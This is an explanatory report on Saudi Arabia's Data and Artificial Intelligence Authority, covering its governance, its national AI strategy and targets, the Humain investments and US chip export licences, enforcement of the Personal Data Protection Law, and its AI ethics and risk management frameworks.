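# The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA): strategy, regulation and the Global AI Summit

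## What SDAIA is, what its strategy promises and who pays for Saudi AI

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) is the Saudi government body in charge of data and artificial intelligence. It runs computer systems that much of the state depends on, writes the rules for government data, leads the national AI strategy, enforces the personal data law and organises the Global AI Summit in Riyadh. King Salman created it on 30 August 2019. Its work is part of Vision 2030, the programme to make the Saudi economy less dependent on oil.

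SDAIA builds for the state's own needs, and its projects include Hexagon, a very large government data centre in Riyadh. It does not pay for the commercial side of Saudi AI, meaning the chip deals with American companies and the data centres that rent out computing power. That money comes mostly from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, called the Public Investment Fund (PIF), and from the state oil company Aramco, which spend it through a company called Humain.

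### The founding order and the board

English-language sources call the document that founded SDAIA a royal order or a royal decree. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), an encyclopaedia entry, describes the authority as independent and directly linked to the prime minister. "Independent" here means that no ministry stands above SDAIA, not that it is distant from the ruler. In 2019 King Salman was his own prime minister, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, then his deputy, became SDAIA's chairman. The crown prince has since become prime minister and kept the chair, so SDAIA now answers to its own chairman. Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA President* (2026), which reports a statement by Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, who runs the authority day to day, gives the crown prince both titles.

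Security officials had a large share of the board from the start. According to Ajel News' *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019), order number 74167 gave seats to eight office-holders:

- the minister of interior
- the national security adviser
- the chief of general intelligence
- the head of state security
- the minister of finance
- the minister of trade and investment
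- the minister of communications and information technology
- the minister of economy and planning

Half of them work in policing, intelligence or national security. The ministers of health, education and justice, whose departments hold some of the most sensitive files on citizens, did not get seats.

The crown prince certainly chairs the board in 2026, but its other members are less certain. The order listed offices rather than people, so each seat should pass to the next holder of the office unless a later order changed the list. If the list still holds, the board would include Abdulaziz Al-Howairini and Khalid Al-Humaidan, whom the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Members of the Board* page lists as the heads of state security and general intelligence. At least one seat must have changed, because the government has since split the ministry of trade and investment in two.

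### The three bodies, and the agencies next door

The National Information Center, the oldest part of SDAIA, dates from 1979 and belonged to the Ministry of Interior before it moved to the new authority. It operates the government's cloud services, and Saudipedia describes it as the only entity with the right to store government data. By Saudipedia's count, the National Data Bank joins more than 150 government datasets, and the Deem government cloud hosts over 149 government data centres and serves forty government entities. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) explains that a unit called Estishraf mines the pooled data for the country's leaders. Ordinary Saudis know the authority through its apps, mainly Nafath, the single login for public services, and Tawakkalna, which began during the pandemic.

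The National Data Management Office writes the rules on data and checks that government bodies follow them. In September 2020 SDAIA adopted five data policies. One sorts government data into four levels, from public to top secret, and the others cover personal data, data sharing, freedom of information and open data. The National Center for AI is responsible for doing research, building AI systems and training experts.

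The operator of the state's databases and the office that enforces the rules on handling data share a president and a board. This saves a lot of negotiation between agencies, but if the National Information Center mishandles a citizen's record, the authority responsible for enforcing the rules also runs the centre.

Three other regulators work close by:

- The Digital Government Authority, founded in 2021, sets and measures standards for how government bodies put their services online.
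- The National Cybersecurity Authority sets security controls, monitors compliance with them and writes the framework for responding to attacks.
- The Communications, Space and Technology Commission regulates the telecoms, space and technology markets.

A ministry putting a chatbot on its website would have to consider the first for service quality, the second for security and SDAIA for the data that went into the chatbot.

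### The 2020 strategy and its targets

SDAIA launched the National Strategy for Data and AI on 21 October 2020. It has two stages. Until 2030, Saudi Arabia is to use data and AI for its own priorities, starting with education, government, healthcare, energy and mobility, and to build an advantage in a few niches. After 2030, it is to become an exporter.

Four targets for 2030 are cited repeatedly: a place among the world's top 15 AI nations, about $20 billion of investment, 20,000 specialists and 300 startups. The investment target consists of SAR 30 billion from abroad and SAR 45 billion from local private and government sources. The 20,000 comprises about 15,000 specialists, whom SDAIA defined as graduates of the field, and about 5,000 experts who work on innovation. The published strategy's list of targets includes a top-10 place for open data and a top-20 place for scientific publications,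 but not the top-15 target. That target appears in Saudipedia and in DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a paper by a consultancy with no connection to the Digital Government Authority. Neither names an index. Because a country's rank can vary widely between indexes, it would be hard to show that Saudi Arabia had missed the target.

Progress is hard to judge because the published figures mostly don't measure the strategy's targets. In September, Joudah (2026), in *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI*, reported that more than a million people had been trained. That is about fifty times the strategy's target for specialists, but it counts people who have taken some training, so it is better compared with the goal of basic data and AI literacy for about 40% of the workforce. An anonymous website, Saudi Vision 2030, lists $9.1 billion in investment and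 664 companies on its page *SDAIA (Saudi Data and AI Authority)*. The origin of both figures is unknown, and the company count may include older firms that adopted AI only last year.

Part of the investment target is better documented. Aramco is putting SAR 9.9 billion in cash into Humain during 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, has agreed to provide the company with another SAR 2.5 billion in financing, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026). The total of SAR 12.4 billion for one company in one year is more than a quarter of the local target, and all of it comes from institutions that the Saudi state controls. Because SDAIA counts government money, the target is a poor test of whether private investors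 find Saudi AI attractive.

| Target for 2030 | Latest figure | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 AI nation | No agreed figure | The target has no named index |
| About $20 billion (SAR 75 billion) | $9.1 billion in all; about $3.3 billion for Humain alone | The total is from an anonymous website; the Humain sum adds two announced deals from 2026 |
| About 20,000 specialists and experts | Over 1 million people trained | Press report, September 2026; not a count of specialists |
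| About 300 startups | 664 companies | Anonymous website; not a count of startups |

The strategy also promised "open data by default" across government from 2025 onwards, with exceptions for security and privacy. In June 2026, SDAIA issued a Data Monetization Policy, which lets government bodies earn revenue from products they make from their data. The policy forbids the sale of raw data and limits private buyers to licensed and approved purposes. The two commitments can coexist if ministries publish the raw data and charge only for what they add, but a ministry that hopes to sell an analysis has a reason to withhold the data behind it.

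SDAIA also set out to enact "the most welcoming legislation for Data & AI businesses and talents". It now fines businesses under the data protection law. Many regulators have a duty to promote the industry they supervise, and SDAIA raises the usual worry that when the two duties conflict, the regulator will tend to put the one with a target first.

### The Year of AI and the AI-First draft

In March 2026 the Council of Ministers declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence". The label creates no obligations by itself. SDAIA has used it for outreach, most recently in a university programme that Hassan (2026) reported in November in *SDAIA launches Year of Artificial Intelligence initiative in universities*. It has also used the year to write rules quickly. In July, DGA Group listed nine new instruments on data and AI, seven of them from SDAIA. Only the Data Monetization Policy and a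 non-binding risk management framework were final at the time. The rest were under consultation or had just completed it, including the Responsible AI Policy, which contains duties for companies as well as the state.

The draft AI-First Policy would have public bodies consider AI first whenever they design a service or reorganise their work. It also calls for human oversight, data protection and cybersecurity, and expects each body to have the staff, data and management structure to use AI properly. The public had until 28 July 2026 to comment. The policy was still a draft when its status was last confirmed, so it is best read as a proposal and not yet as a duty on ministries.

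If SDAIA does instruct public bodies to consider AI first, the policy will create customers for Humain, the state's own AI supplier. DGA Group says the Ministry of Commerce has already taken up a cluster of Nvidia chips from Humain and expects other ministries to feel pressure to follow.

### Who owns and who spends

PIF launched Humain in May 2025 to cover the whole AI business, from data centres and cloud services to models and applications. It moved an older venture, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into Humain the same year, as Wamda (2025) noted. PIF and Aramco then agreed to pool their AI holdings, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reported the closing of the deal on 1 November 2026. PIF now owns 51% and Aramco 49%. Aramco is contributing cash and its AI, computing and digital assets.

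SDAIA is not an owner, lender or buyer in any of these transactions. Formally, policy and public systems are separate from commercial investment, but their leadership overlaps. The crown prince chairs both SDAIA and PIF. The minister of economy and planning, whose office had a seat on SDAIA's 2019 board, chairs the National Infrastructure Fund, which is lending to Humain. Even without any impropriety, this overlap is difficult for SDAIA officials, because a ruling against Humain would be a ruling against an investment overseen by their own chairman.

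Humain wants 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030. (Engineers measure a data centre by the electricity it can draw; a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Its announced deals are enormous:

- **Nvidia.** In May 2025 NVIDIA, the American company whose processors train and run most large AI models, described a plan for up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand chips over five years. By November that had become as many as 600,000 chips in three years, some of them for sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*.
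- **Other chipmakers.** Fortune (2025) reported a $10 billion agreement with Nvidia's rival AMD for 500 megawatts within five years, 200 megawatts with Qualcomm starting in 2026, and a partnership with the startup Groq.
- **American users.** Elon Musk's xAI is to develop a site of more than 500 megawatts with Humain, partly to train its Grok models, and Amazon's cloud division is to run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, as TechAfrica News (2025) relayed.

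The most recent plan with dates is much smaller. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia set out a programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, which is less than 3% of the 2030 goal. The first phase starts in the last quarter of 2026, and large-scale deployment follows from mid-2027. Fifty of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. So far, Humain's business looks a lot like renting data-centre capacity to American AI companies.

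It will also need far more money than it has announced. At the AMD deal's rate of $20 million per megawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost about $60 billion. This estimate is crude, since chip prices change and tenants may bring their own hardware, but it is three times the 2020 strategy's investment target and more than twenty times Aramco's cash.

### The American licences

Even with a signed Nvidia contract, Saudi buyers need an export licence from the US Commerce Department to import the most advanced American processors, and the department can refuse, delay or attach conditions. In November 2025 it cleared up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain and the same number for G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) compares that approval with Humain's statement earlier the same day that it would buy 600,000 chips.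 The approval covered about 6% of that number. Chips for Humain's American sites need no export licence, so the gap is narrower than this suggests, but it is still wide. The first cluster of 18,000 chips and the 27,000 in the October programme would together exceed the 35,000 approved, if they are separate orders.

The US position shifted again in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Commerce Department finalised a rule on AI exports, according to Combs (2026) in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*. The aim is to stop Chinese developers from training models remotely on American chips in third-country data centres, according to Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). For a company that plans to rent out computing power worldwide, limits on remote access matter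 nearly as much as limits on chip shipments. Some members of Congress want to go further and write chip controls into the annual defence bill.

The two analysts Hancock interviewed expect existing contracts to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute pointed out that they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected more checks on how buyers use the chips and fewer big announcements. That forecast seems sensible, and it means American officials will control the pace of the Saudi build-out. SDAIA's written policies can't change that, except perhaps by persuading those officials that Saudi controls on data and access are sound.

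Abu Dhabi depends on the same licences, although Washington loosened its restrictions on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. Its counterpart to Humain is G42, which is developing Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with Nvidia and other American partners. A separate Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the emirate created in 2024, sets policy. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both the council and G42. Like Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi therefore has separate institutions for policy and business, with one senior royal over both. SDAIA is more unusual than the council because it also runs the state's databases and enforces a privacy law.

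### ALLaM: where SDAIA's role ends

ALLaM is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, built to work primarily in Arabic. It began at SDAIA's National Center for AI, which the 2020 strategy had assigned to develop AI systems as well as direct research.

Humain now has ALLaM. When Amazon extended its partnership with the company in November 2025, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) called ALLaM Humain's own model, and the PIF and Aramco release of November 2026 also lists it among the company's assets. It remains unclear whether Humain paid for the model, whether SDAIA kept any rights in it after the handover, and what happened to any government data used to train it. The last question matters most because SDAIA holds so much data.

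The handover suggests that SDAIA can start developing a technology the market has not supplied, but that once there is a product to sell, it goes to the company with the capital. This fits the 2020 strategy, which listed commercialisation among the aims of public research.

The division between SDAIA and Humain is less clear in public digital services, which are the responsibility of SDAIA and the Digital Government Authority. Amazon and Humain also plan a marketplace of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, for government services. Humain would be entering this area with ALLaM, a model that SDAIA started. If a ministry put an ALLaM assistant on its website, SDAIA could act under the data protection law if the assistant leaked citizens' records, but its AI rules, as they stood in July 2026, offered only guidance and drafts for cases where the assistant gave citizens bad advice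 about their benefits.

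## Personal data protection: the law SDAIA enforces

The Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) governs how companies and public bodies in Saudi Arabia collect, use and share information about identifiable people. A royal decree enacted it on 16 September 2021, and the government expected it to take effect the following March. According to O'Connell's *An overview of Saudi Arabia's amended Personal Data Protection Law*, the government instead effectively suspended the law, consulted the public and amended it in March 2023.

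The law places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The amendment mostly loosened the rules for controllers. According to Baker McKenzie's *New amendments have been introduced to the Personal Data Protection Law*, it gave them more scope to collect data from third parties, reuse it for new purposes and disclose it. The amended law took effect on 14 September 2023. Controllers then had a year to comply, so full enforcement began on 14 September 2024.

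SDAIA sets the detailed rules in an Implementing Regulation, issued a week before the law took effect, and a separate regulation on sending data abroad. It replaced the data-transfer regulation in September 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*.

### Scope, consent and people's rights

The *Personal Data Protection Law* (official English text, Ministry of Investment, 2025) applies to any use of personal data inside Saudi Arabia and to anyone abroad who handles the data of people living in the country (Article 2). A chatbot company in California with users in Jeddah therefore has to comply even if it has no Saudi office, though Article 33 leaves SDAIA to work out how to enforce the law abroad. The law exempts purely personal or family use.

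Consent is the default. People can withdraw it at any time, and a company can't make it a condition of a service unless the service directly depends on the data. Article 6 lets a controller do without consent in four situations:

- The use serves the person's actual interests, and contacting them is impossible or difficult.
- Another law provides for the use, or it carries out an agreement the person has made.
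- The controller is a public body and needs the data for security or judicial purposes.
- The controller has a legitimate interest, such as preventing fraud, that doesn't override the person's rights and interests.

Legitimate interest is never a legal ground for processing sensitive data, which includes health records, ethnic origin, religious and political beliefs, and biometric data that identify a person. *The Implementing Regulation of the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) also bars public bodies from relying on this ground.

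People have the right to know why a controller is collecting their data, see the data, get a readable copy, correct mistakes and have data destroyed when no longer needed. A controller has 30 days to act on a request and can take 30 more if it explains the delay. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia issues Implementing Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2023) pointed out that this is tighter than the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows up to three months for complex requests. The list of rights does not include having a human review an automated decision.

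After a breach that may cause harm, the controller must notify SDAIA within 72 hours and tell the people affected without undue delay. SDAIA's guidance sets no minimum number of victims, and Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia publishes guidance on data breach notification* infers that controllers must report breaches of any size. On that reading, a hospital that emails one patient's file to the wrong address must report it.

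A controller may send personal data abroad only for a permitted purpose, such as carrying out a contract with the person the data concerns. Three conditions also apply: the transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, the destination must protect data at least as well as Saudi law does, and the controller must transfer no more data than it needs. SDAIA assesses the destination's protection. Its transfer regulation, as Saudi Gazette reported, exempts some controllers from the second and third conditions. The law permits no exemption of this kind from the national security condition. Only extreme necessity, such as the need to save a life or treat disease, overrides all three conditions.

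### What an AI developer has to do

The law doesn't mention AI, but it affects AI developers as soon as they start collecting data. A company that trains a language model on web pages collects personal data even if it doesn't want to. Article 10 allows collection from public sources, and the regulation adds that the collection must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The company still needs a legal ground for using the data. It can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so legitimate interest is the realistic choice. But that ground doesn't cover data about people's illnesses, religion or politics, and web pages contain a lot of it.

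Developers could filter out the sensitive material or anonymise the data. Anonymised data fall outside the law altogether, but the regulation requires that re-identification be impossible, which few developers could promise for a large body of text. Article 27 also allows research without consent if the data don't specifically identify anyone. A university could probably rely on this exception more easily than a company selling a chatbot.

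A telecoms company that recorded support calls to resolve complaints needs fresh consent or another listed justification to train a voice assistant on them, because that is a new purpose. If it hires an AI supplier to process the calls and the supplier uses them for its own model against instructions, the supplier becomes a controller under the regulation and is directly liable.

Once the system is running, the controller must tell people if it makes decisions about them solely by automated means. Their consent to such decisions must be explicit. PwC's *KSA Personal Data Protection Law Series* gives the example of a box the person has to tick. But the consent requirement appears in an article about the form consent takes, so a company that relies on a contract instead of consent could argue that the requirement doesn't apply. A lender would have more trouble arguing this, because Article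 24 separately requires explicit consent to collect credit data.

The law is least settled on deletion. When someone makes a valid request to have their personal data destroyed, the controller must destroy every copy, including backups. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a trained model that can reproduce a person's phone number counts as a copy.

### Penalties and the enforcement record

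The law allows prison only for individuals who disclose or publish sensitive data to harm someone or for personal gain. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of SAR 3 million (about $800,000), or both. The Public Prosecution brings these cases to court.

SDAIA's own committees handle all other violations. They can issue a warning or a fine of up to SAR 5 million (about $1.3 million), or up to twice that for repeat violations. The cap doesn't rise with turnover, so the maximum fine is a serious threat to a clinic but a minor expense for a large technology company.

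According to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026), an organisation has five days to respond after SDAIA notifies it of an alleged violation. To see the claim, it must first get its representative approved on an electronic platform. The committee has 15 days to notify the parties of its decision, and the organisation then has 60 days to appeal to a court.

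By mid-January 2026 SDAIA had announced 48 decisions on violations of the Personal Data Protection Law, all made in 2025. The violations included unlawful collection and processing, disclosure without legal justification and inadequate safeguards, according to Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations*, which carries the state news agency's text. A&O Shearman's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law* gives the same total, citing public statements. It is good evidence that SDAIA made the announcement, but it doesn't provide a separate count.

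Another batch of decisions followed in late June 2026. Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تغرّم وتنذر جهات خالفت نظام حماية البيانات الشخصية* and Okaz, both Saudi news outlets, reported fines and warnings for marketing without explicit consent, missing the 72-hour deadline and failing to appoint a data protection officer. Okaz also listed poor security and a lack of systems for answering people's requests promptly. These are ordinary compliance failures. Neither outlet gave the number of decisions.

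SDAIA's announcements did not name the offenders or give the size of any fine. Article 38 lets a committee order that a summary of a final decision be published at the violator's expense, but doesn't require it. In 2025 Saleh, Ahmad and colleagues reported in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that there was little public information about SDAIA's proceedings or fines. The later announcements added only a little more. Alsubaie, in *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, calls 2025 a turning point, and 48 decisions in the first full year do suggest a working regulator. But without names or sums, an outsider can't tell whether those decisions were warnings to small shops or large fines on banks.

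### Auditors, new drafts and the sale of government data

Article 33 allows SDAIA to license some private firms to certify controllers and processors, and others to audit how controllers handle data. In 2026 SDAIA drafted standards for both. It opened the consultation on auditors in July, according to Almowaten's *"سدايا" تستطلع المرئيات حول مشروع دليل معايير تراخيص أنشطة التدقيق والفحص* (2026). The stated aims are better compliance and more public trust, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public Feedback on Draft Guidelines*. Licensed auditors could extend SDAIA's reach considerably, since a committee that waits for complaints will miss many violations. There is no report that SDAIA has adopted any of these standards.

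The Implementing Regulation is also changing slowly. SDAIA consulted on amendments in April and May 2025, and again from 6 October to 5 November 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments* lists both rounds but no adoption. The latest draft would clarify the rules on storing personal data, among other things, according to Al Watan's *سدايا تطرح تعديلات لائحة حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026). Those clauses could matter more than the rest of the draft to a company choosing between a Saudi data centre and a foreign one.

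Businesses can already get some help from SDAIA before they launch a product. In October 2026, it opened two months of registration for a regulatory sandbox, where private firms are directly supervised while they test products that use personal data, according to Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تفتح التسجيل لمسار حماية البيانات الشخصية*.

The Data Monetization Policy, which bars the sale of raw data, is already final. The PDPL further limits what government bodies can put in the products they sell. For example, the health ministry might want to sell a drug company an analysis of diabetes by district. The PDPL doesn't apply if nobody is identifiable, because the figures aren't personal data. But if the buyer could trace a row back to a patient, the ministry would generally need that patient's explicit consent, because public bodies can't rely on legitimate interest and nobody can rely on it for sensitive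 data, which includes health data. Small districts and rare diseases are the hard cases, because even a table of totals can identify someone.

### The same record at a bank and at a security agency

A bank and a security agency might both hold a customer's name, national ID number and photograph, the bank to open an account and the agency for an investigation.

| | Bank | Security agency |
|---|---|---|
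| Consent | Unnecessary where another law or the customer's contract covers the use; necessary for marketing | Unnecessary if the agency needs the data for security |
| Notice to the customer | Required, including who will receive the data | Not required when the agency gets the data from the bank for security purposes |
| Access to the record | Normally within 30 days | The agency can restrict it for security |
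| Use for a new purpose | Needs consent or another listed justification | Allowed for security or the public interest |
| Ordinary violations | SDAIA can fine the bank up to SAR 5 million | The agency disciplines its own staff; a fine on the agency itself is doubtful |

A few short phrases create this difference. Article 6 removes the need for consent when a public body's processing "is required for security purposes or to satisfy judicial requirements". Article 10 allows public bodies to collect data from others and reuse it when this is "required for public interest or security purposes". Under Article 13, an agency that collects data directly does not have to identify the collector if the collection "is for security purposes".

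Article 15 allows the bank to hand over the record if the agency requests it on the same grounds. Article 16 prohibits many other disclosures, including those that would endanger someone, but its prohibitions don't apply to these requests. Under the same article, the bank must refuse to show customers their own data if disclosure would threaten security or if it "harms the reputation of the Kingdom".

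Under the PDPL, the agency must still keep the data secure, check their accuracy, collect no more than it needs and report breaches to SDAIA. However, the law doesn't define "security purposes" or require a judge to approve a request. Other Saudi laws may impose such a check, but the PDPL largely lets the agency decide for itself what it needs.

It is less clear who can be fined. The English text of Article 36 applies fines to any person with "a special natural or legal capacity", where "special" probably translates an Arabic word that can also mean "private". If it means "private" here, SDAIA can fine the bank but not the agency. Article 39 fits that reading, since it requires public bodies to discipline employees who break the law. An official who leaks sensitive data for personal gain could still go to prison.

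### Can SDAIA police the state?

The usual objection to SDAIA's role is that it can't be an independent judge of how the Saudi state uses data. SMEX (2022), a digital rights organisation, compared the original law with the GDPR and noted that public bodies could restrict people's access to their own data for security purposes. The 2023 amendment kept that power. The fuller objection combines the exemptions with SDAIA's structure, and its premises don't all have equally good evidence:

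1. **SDAIA runs systems it would have to investigate.** This is well documented. They include Nafath, Tawakkalna and the government cloud. Nafath's login records could show which services a person used and when, so misuse would be a serious matter.
2. **Security chiefs help to govern SDAIA.** They held half the seats on the original board. The present membership is less certain, and a seat on the board is not proof that anyone has interfered in a case.
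3. **SDAIA's president controls the outcome of cases.** Article 36 has the president appoint the committees, write their rules, set their members' pay and approve their decisions, personally or through a delegate. Clyde & Co calls the committees "independent" and mentions their fixed terms and mix of technical and legal expertise. Those are useful safeguards, but a committee whose decisions need the president's approval is not independent of SDAIA.
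4. **Outsiders have few ways to challenge inaction.** The law gives a right of appeal to anyone a committee rules against. It has no matching appeal for a person whose complaint SDAIA rejects.

If all four hold, SDAIA could ignore a violation by one of its own units and the public might never find out. None of this shows that it has done so. The strongest part of the objection is that outsiders cannot check, because the decisions are secret.

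SDAIA argues that data protection and economic growth belong together. Arab News' *AI watchdog building a national framework to protect personal data* (2026) relayed SDAIA's statement in December that it is developing systems to keep people's data secure, in line with Vision 2030's aim of promoting a data-driven economy "while safeguarding the data rights of individuals". A single authority also has practical advantages. Engineers who run government databases know where those databases are likely to fail, and a company gets one set of rules and one place to report a breach. The 48 decisions support the claim that this arrangement can discipline organisations, but they are weak evidence that it can discipline the state, because SDAIA has not said whether any of the offenders was a public body.

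The courts offer a partial remedy, since Article 40 lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for compensation and doesn't exclude claims against public bodies. But people have to know about the misuse before they can sue, and the security exemptions make them less likely to find out.

The government could separate the roles without amending the law. Article 30 allows SDAIA to delegate supervision and enforcement to other authorities, so it could hand over complaints about its own systems. Article 1 lets the Council of Ministers choose the regulator, so the Council could appoint another body by resolution.

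## AI ethics principles, risk scoring and the Responsible AI Policy

Saudi Arabia had no law specifically about AI in spring 2026, and the government had announced no plan to write one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. There is no sign that this has changed since. Despite its name, the draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 set no rules for AI systems. It would have let foreign bodies keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws.

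SDAIA relies on three documents. The AI Ethics Principles and the National AI Risk Management Framework are non-binding guidance. The Responsible AI Policy would create binding duties, but it is still a draft, according to available reports.

### The AI Ethics Principles

SDAIA put a draft of the principles out for comment during the Global AI Summit in September 2022, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reported, and issued the final version a year later. There are seven:

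- **Fairness.** Developers should look for bias against people or groups at every stage.
- **Privacy and security.** Systems should protect personal data and keep intruders out.
- **Humanity.** Systems should respect human rights and Saudi cultural values.
- **Social and environmental benefits.** Systems should contribute to society and not harm it.
- **Reliability and safety.** Systems should behave as intended, even in unusual conditions, and people should oversee high-impact decisions.
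- **Transparency and explainability.** People affected by a decision should get the reasons for it and have a way to complain.
- **Accountability and responsibility.** Everyone involved with a system answers for the harm it does, even if they didn't intend it.

How much an organisation has to do depends on the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Law* (Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker, 2024) describes four levels. Systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters, face no restrictions. Limited-risk systems should follow the principles. High-risk systems, which threaten basic rights, should also pass conformity assessments before and after launch, but the document gives no examples of such systems and few details of the assessments. The top level, "unacceptable", rules out systems for social profiling, exploiting children or distorting people's behaviour. The reliability principle separately prohibits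 using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

The principles are strongly worded but have no legal force. Meenagh and colleagues knew of no power SDAIA has to enforce the principles themselves, although an organisation that ignores them may also break a law, such as the Personal Data Protection Law. A company that sold a mass surveillance system to a Saudi security agency would violate the principles but face no penalty under them. The agency could probably rely on the data protection law's security exemptions for much of what it did with the system.

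SDAIA encourages organisations to follow its AI principles with rewards instead of penalties. The final version of the principles added optional registration and "motivational badges", according to LexisNexis' *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved*. SDAIA advises organisations that register and may also measure their compliance, and the badge reflects their progress. A badge could be very valuable to a company that sells to ministries, if the ministries ask for one.

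Organisations should also appoint a head of AI ethics, a compliance lead, an operational lead and an assessor who audits the systems. A small startup would have trouble finding four different people for these roles, and the audit means little if the assessor also built the product.

In September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تحذر من مخاطر تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي دون حوكمة* (2026), a report in a Saudi business daily on a briefing by SDAIA's president, gave a slightly different list of seven principles. It split privacy and security into two and added respect for customs and beliefs. It omitted reliability and safety, as well as transparency and explainability, the principle that gives people reasons for a decision. The difference is probably due to a loose summary by the speaker or the newspaper, since the risk framework SDAIA launched two months earlier uses the original seven and the 2023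 text already covers cultural values under humanity. The 2023 list is therefore still the one to use.

SDAIA has also written non-binding guidelines on generative AI, with one version for the public and one for government. The government version is stricter. It calls for keeping restricted data out of generative AI tools and, according to CMS, for human review of all outputs.

### Scoring risk

The principles leave organisations to work out how risky their systems are, and the National AI Risk Management Framework provides a method for doing so. SDAIA launched the framework on 14 July 2026, according to Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert records its adoption on the same day. Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, the fullest account in English, dates its publication to April.

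An earlier draft of the framework may have been stricter. *National AI Risk Management Framework Released*, an International Trade Administration notice to American exporters, described the draft as setting "compliance requirements" for developers and deployers. Akhbaar24 described the version launched in July as a guidance reference.

The method has five steps, which an organisation repeats for as long as it uses the system:

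1. **Set the context.** The organisation writes down what the system is for, what data go in and out, how much it does by itself and where a person has to check it.
2. **Identify the risks.** It sorts them into seven categories, which include bias, privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse and over-reliance on the system.
3. **Assess them.** It rates each risk for likelihood and impact from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two.
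4. **Treat them.** It can avoid a risk by changing or stopping the system, reduce it with safeguards, transfer part of it through contracts or insurance, or accept it. Each safeguard gets an owner and a deadline. The organisation then scores the risk again and decides whether to launch.
5. **Monitor.** It tracks errors and fairness, investigates incidents and reviews the scores when the data, the model or the use changes.

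Multiplying the ratings gives this matrix:

| Likelihood in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

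The framework's example is a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft memos, meeting summaries and internal reports. The model runs on approved government systems and handles no sensitive material, and a person reviews all its output. The example still lists eight risks, all scored as medium.

One such risk might be a wrong figure in a finished memo. Suppose, using numbers that do not come from SDAIA, that there is a 30% chance of a damaging mistake in a year and the impact would be medium. The score is 3 × 2 = 6. The agency then makes staff check every figure against its source, which cuts the chance to 5% and the score to 2 × 2 = 4. The risk is still rated medium, even though the mistake is now one-sixth as likely. To reach the low band, the agency would have to push the chance below 1% or make the mistake less harmful.

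The scores are useful for ranking risks roughly, but they are poor measurements. The likelihood bands are so uneven that a risk can become a hundred times more likely while its score only quadruples. The top risk rating is also hard to reach. A system with a 40% chance each year of a huge leak of sensitive data scores 12, which is only "high". The framework defines risk as a combination of likelihood, severity and uncertainty about how the model will behave, but the formula leaves out uncertainty, so an agency that is guessing could report the same score as one that knows its system well.

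### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA opened the consultation on the Responsible AI Policy on 3 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), a consultancy's briefing written while the consultation was open, both give 3 May as the last day, though some accounts say it ended in June.

There is no clear report that SDAIA has adopted the policy. The closest is Al-Eqtisadiah's September article, which lists a "framework for policies" on responsible use among the year's initiatives. That could refer to this policy or to the draft, so it is safer to treat the policy as a proposal.

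The policy would cover government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in Saudi Arabia. Read literally, this includes a student using a chatbot. Mandatory compliance would start with large companies and organisations in high-risk sectors.

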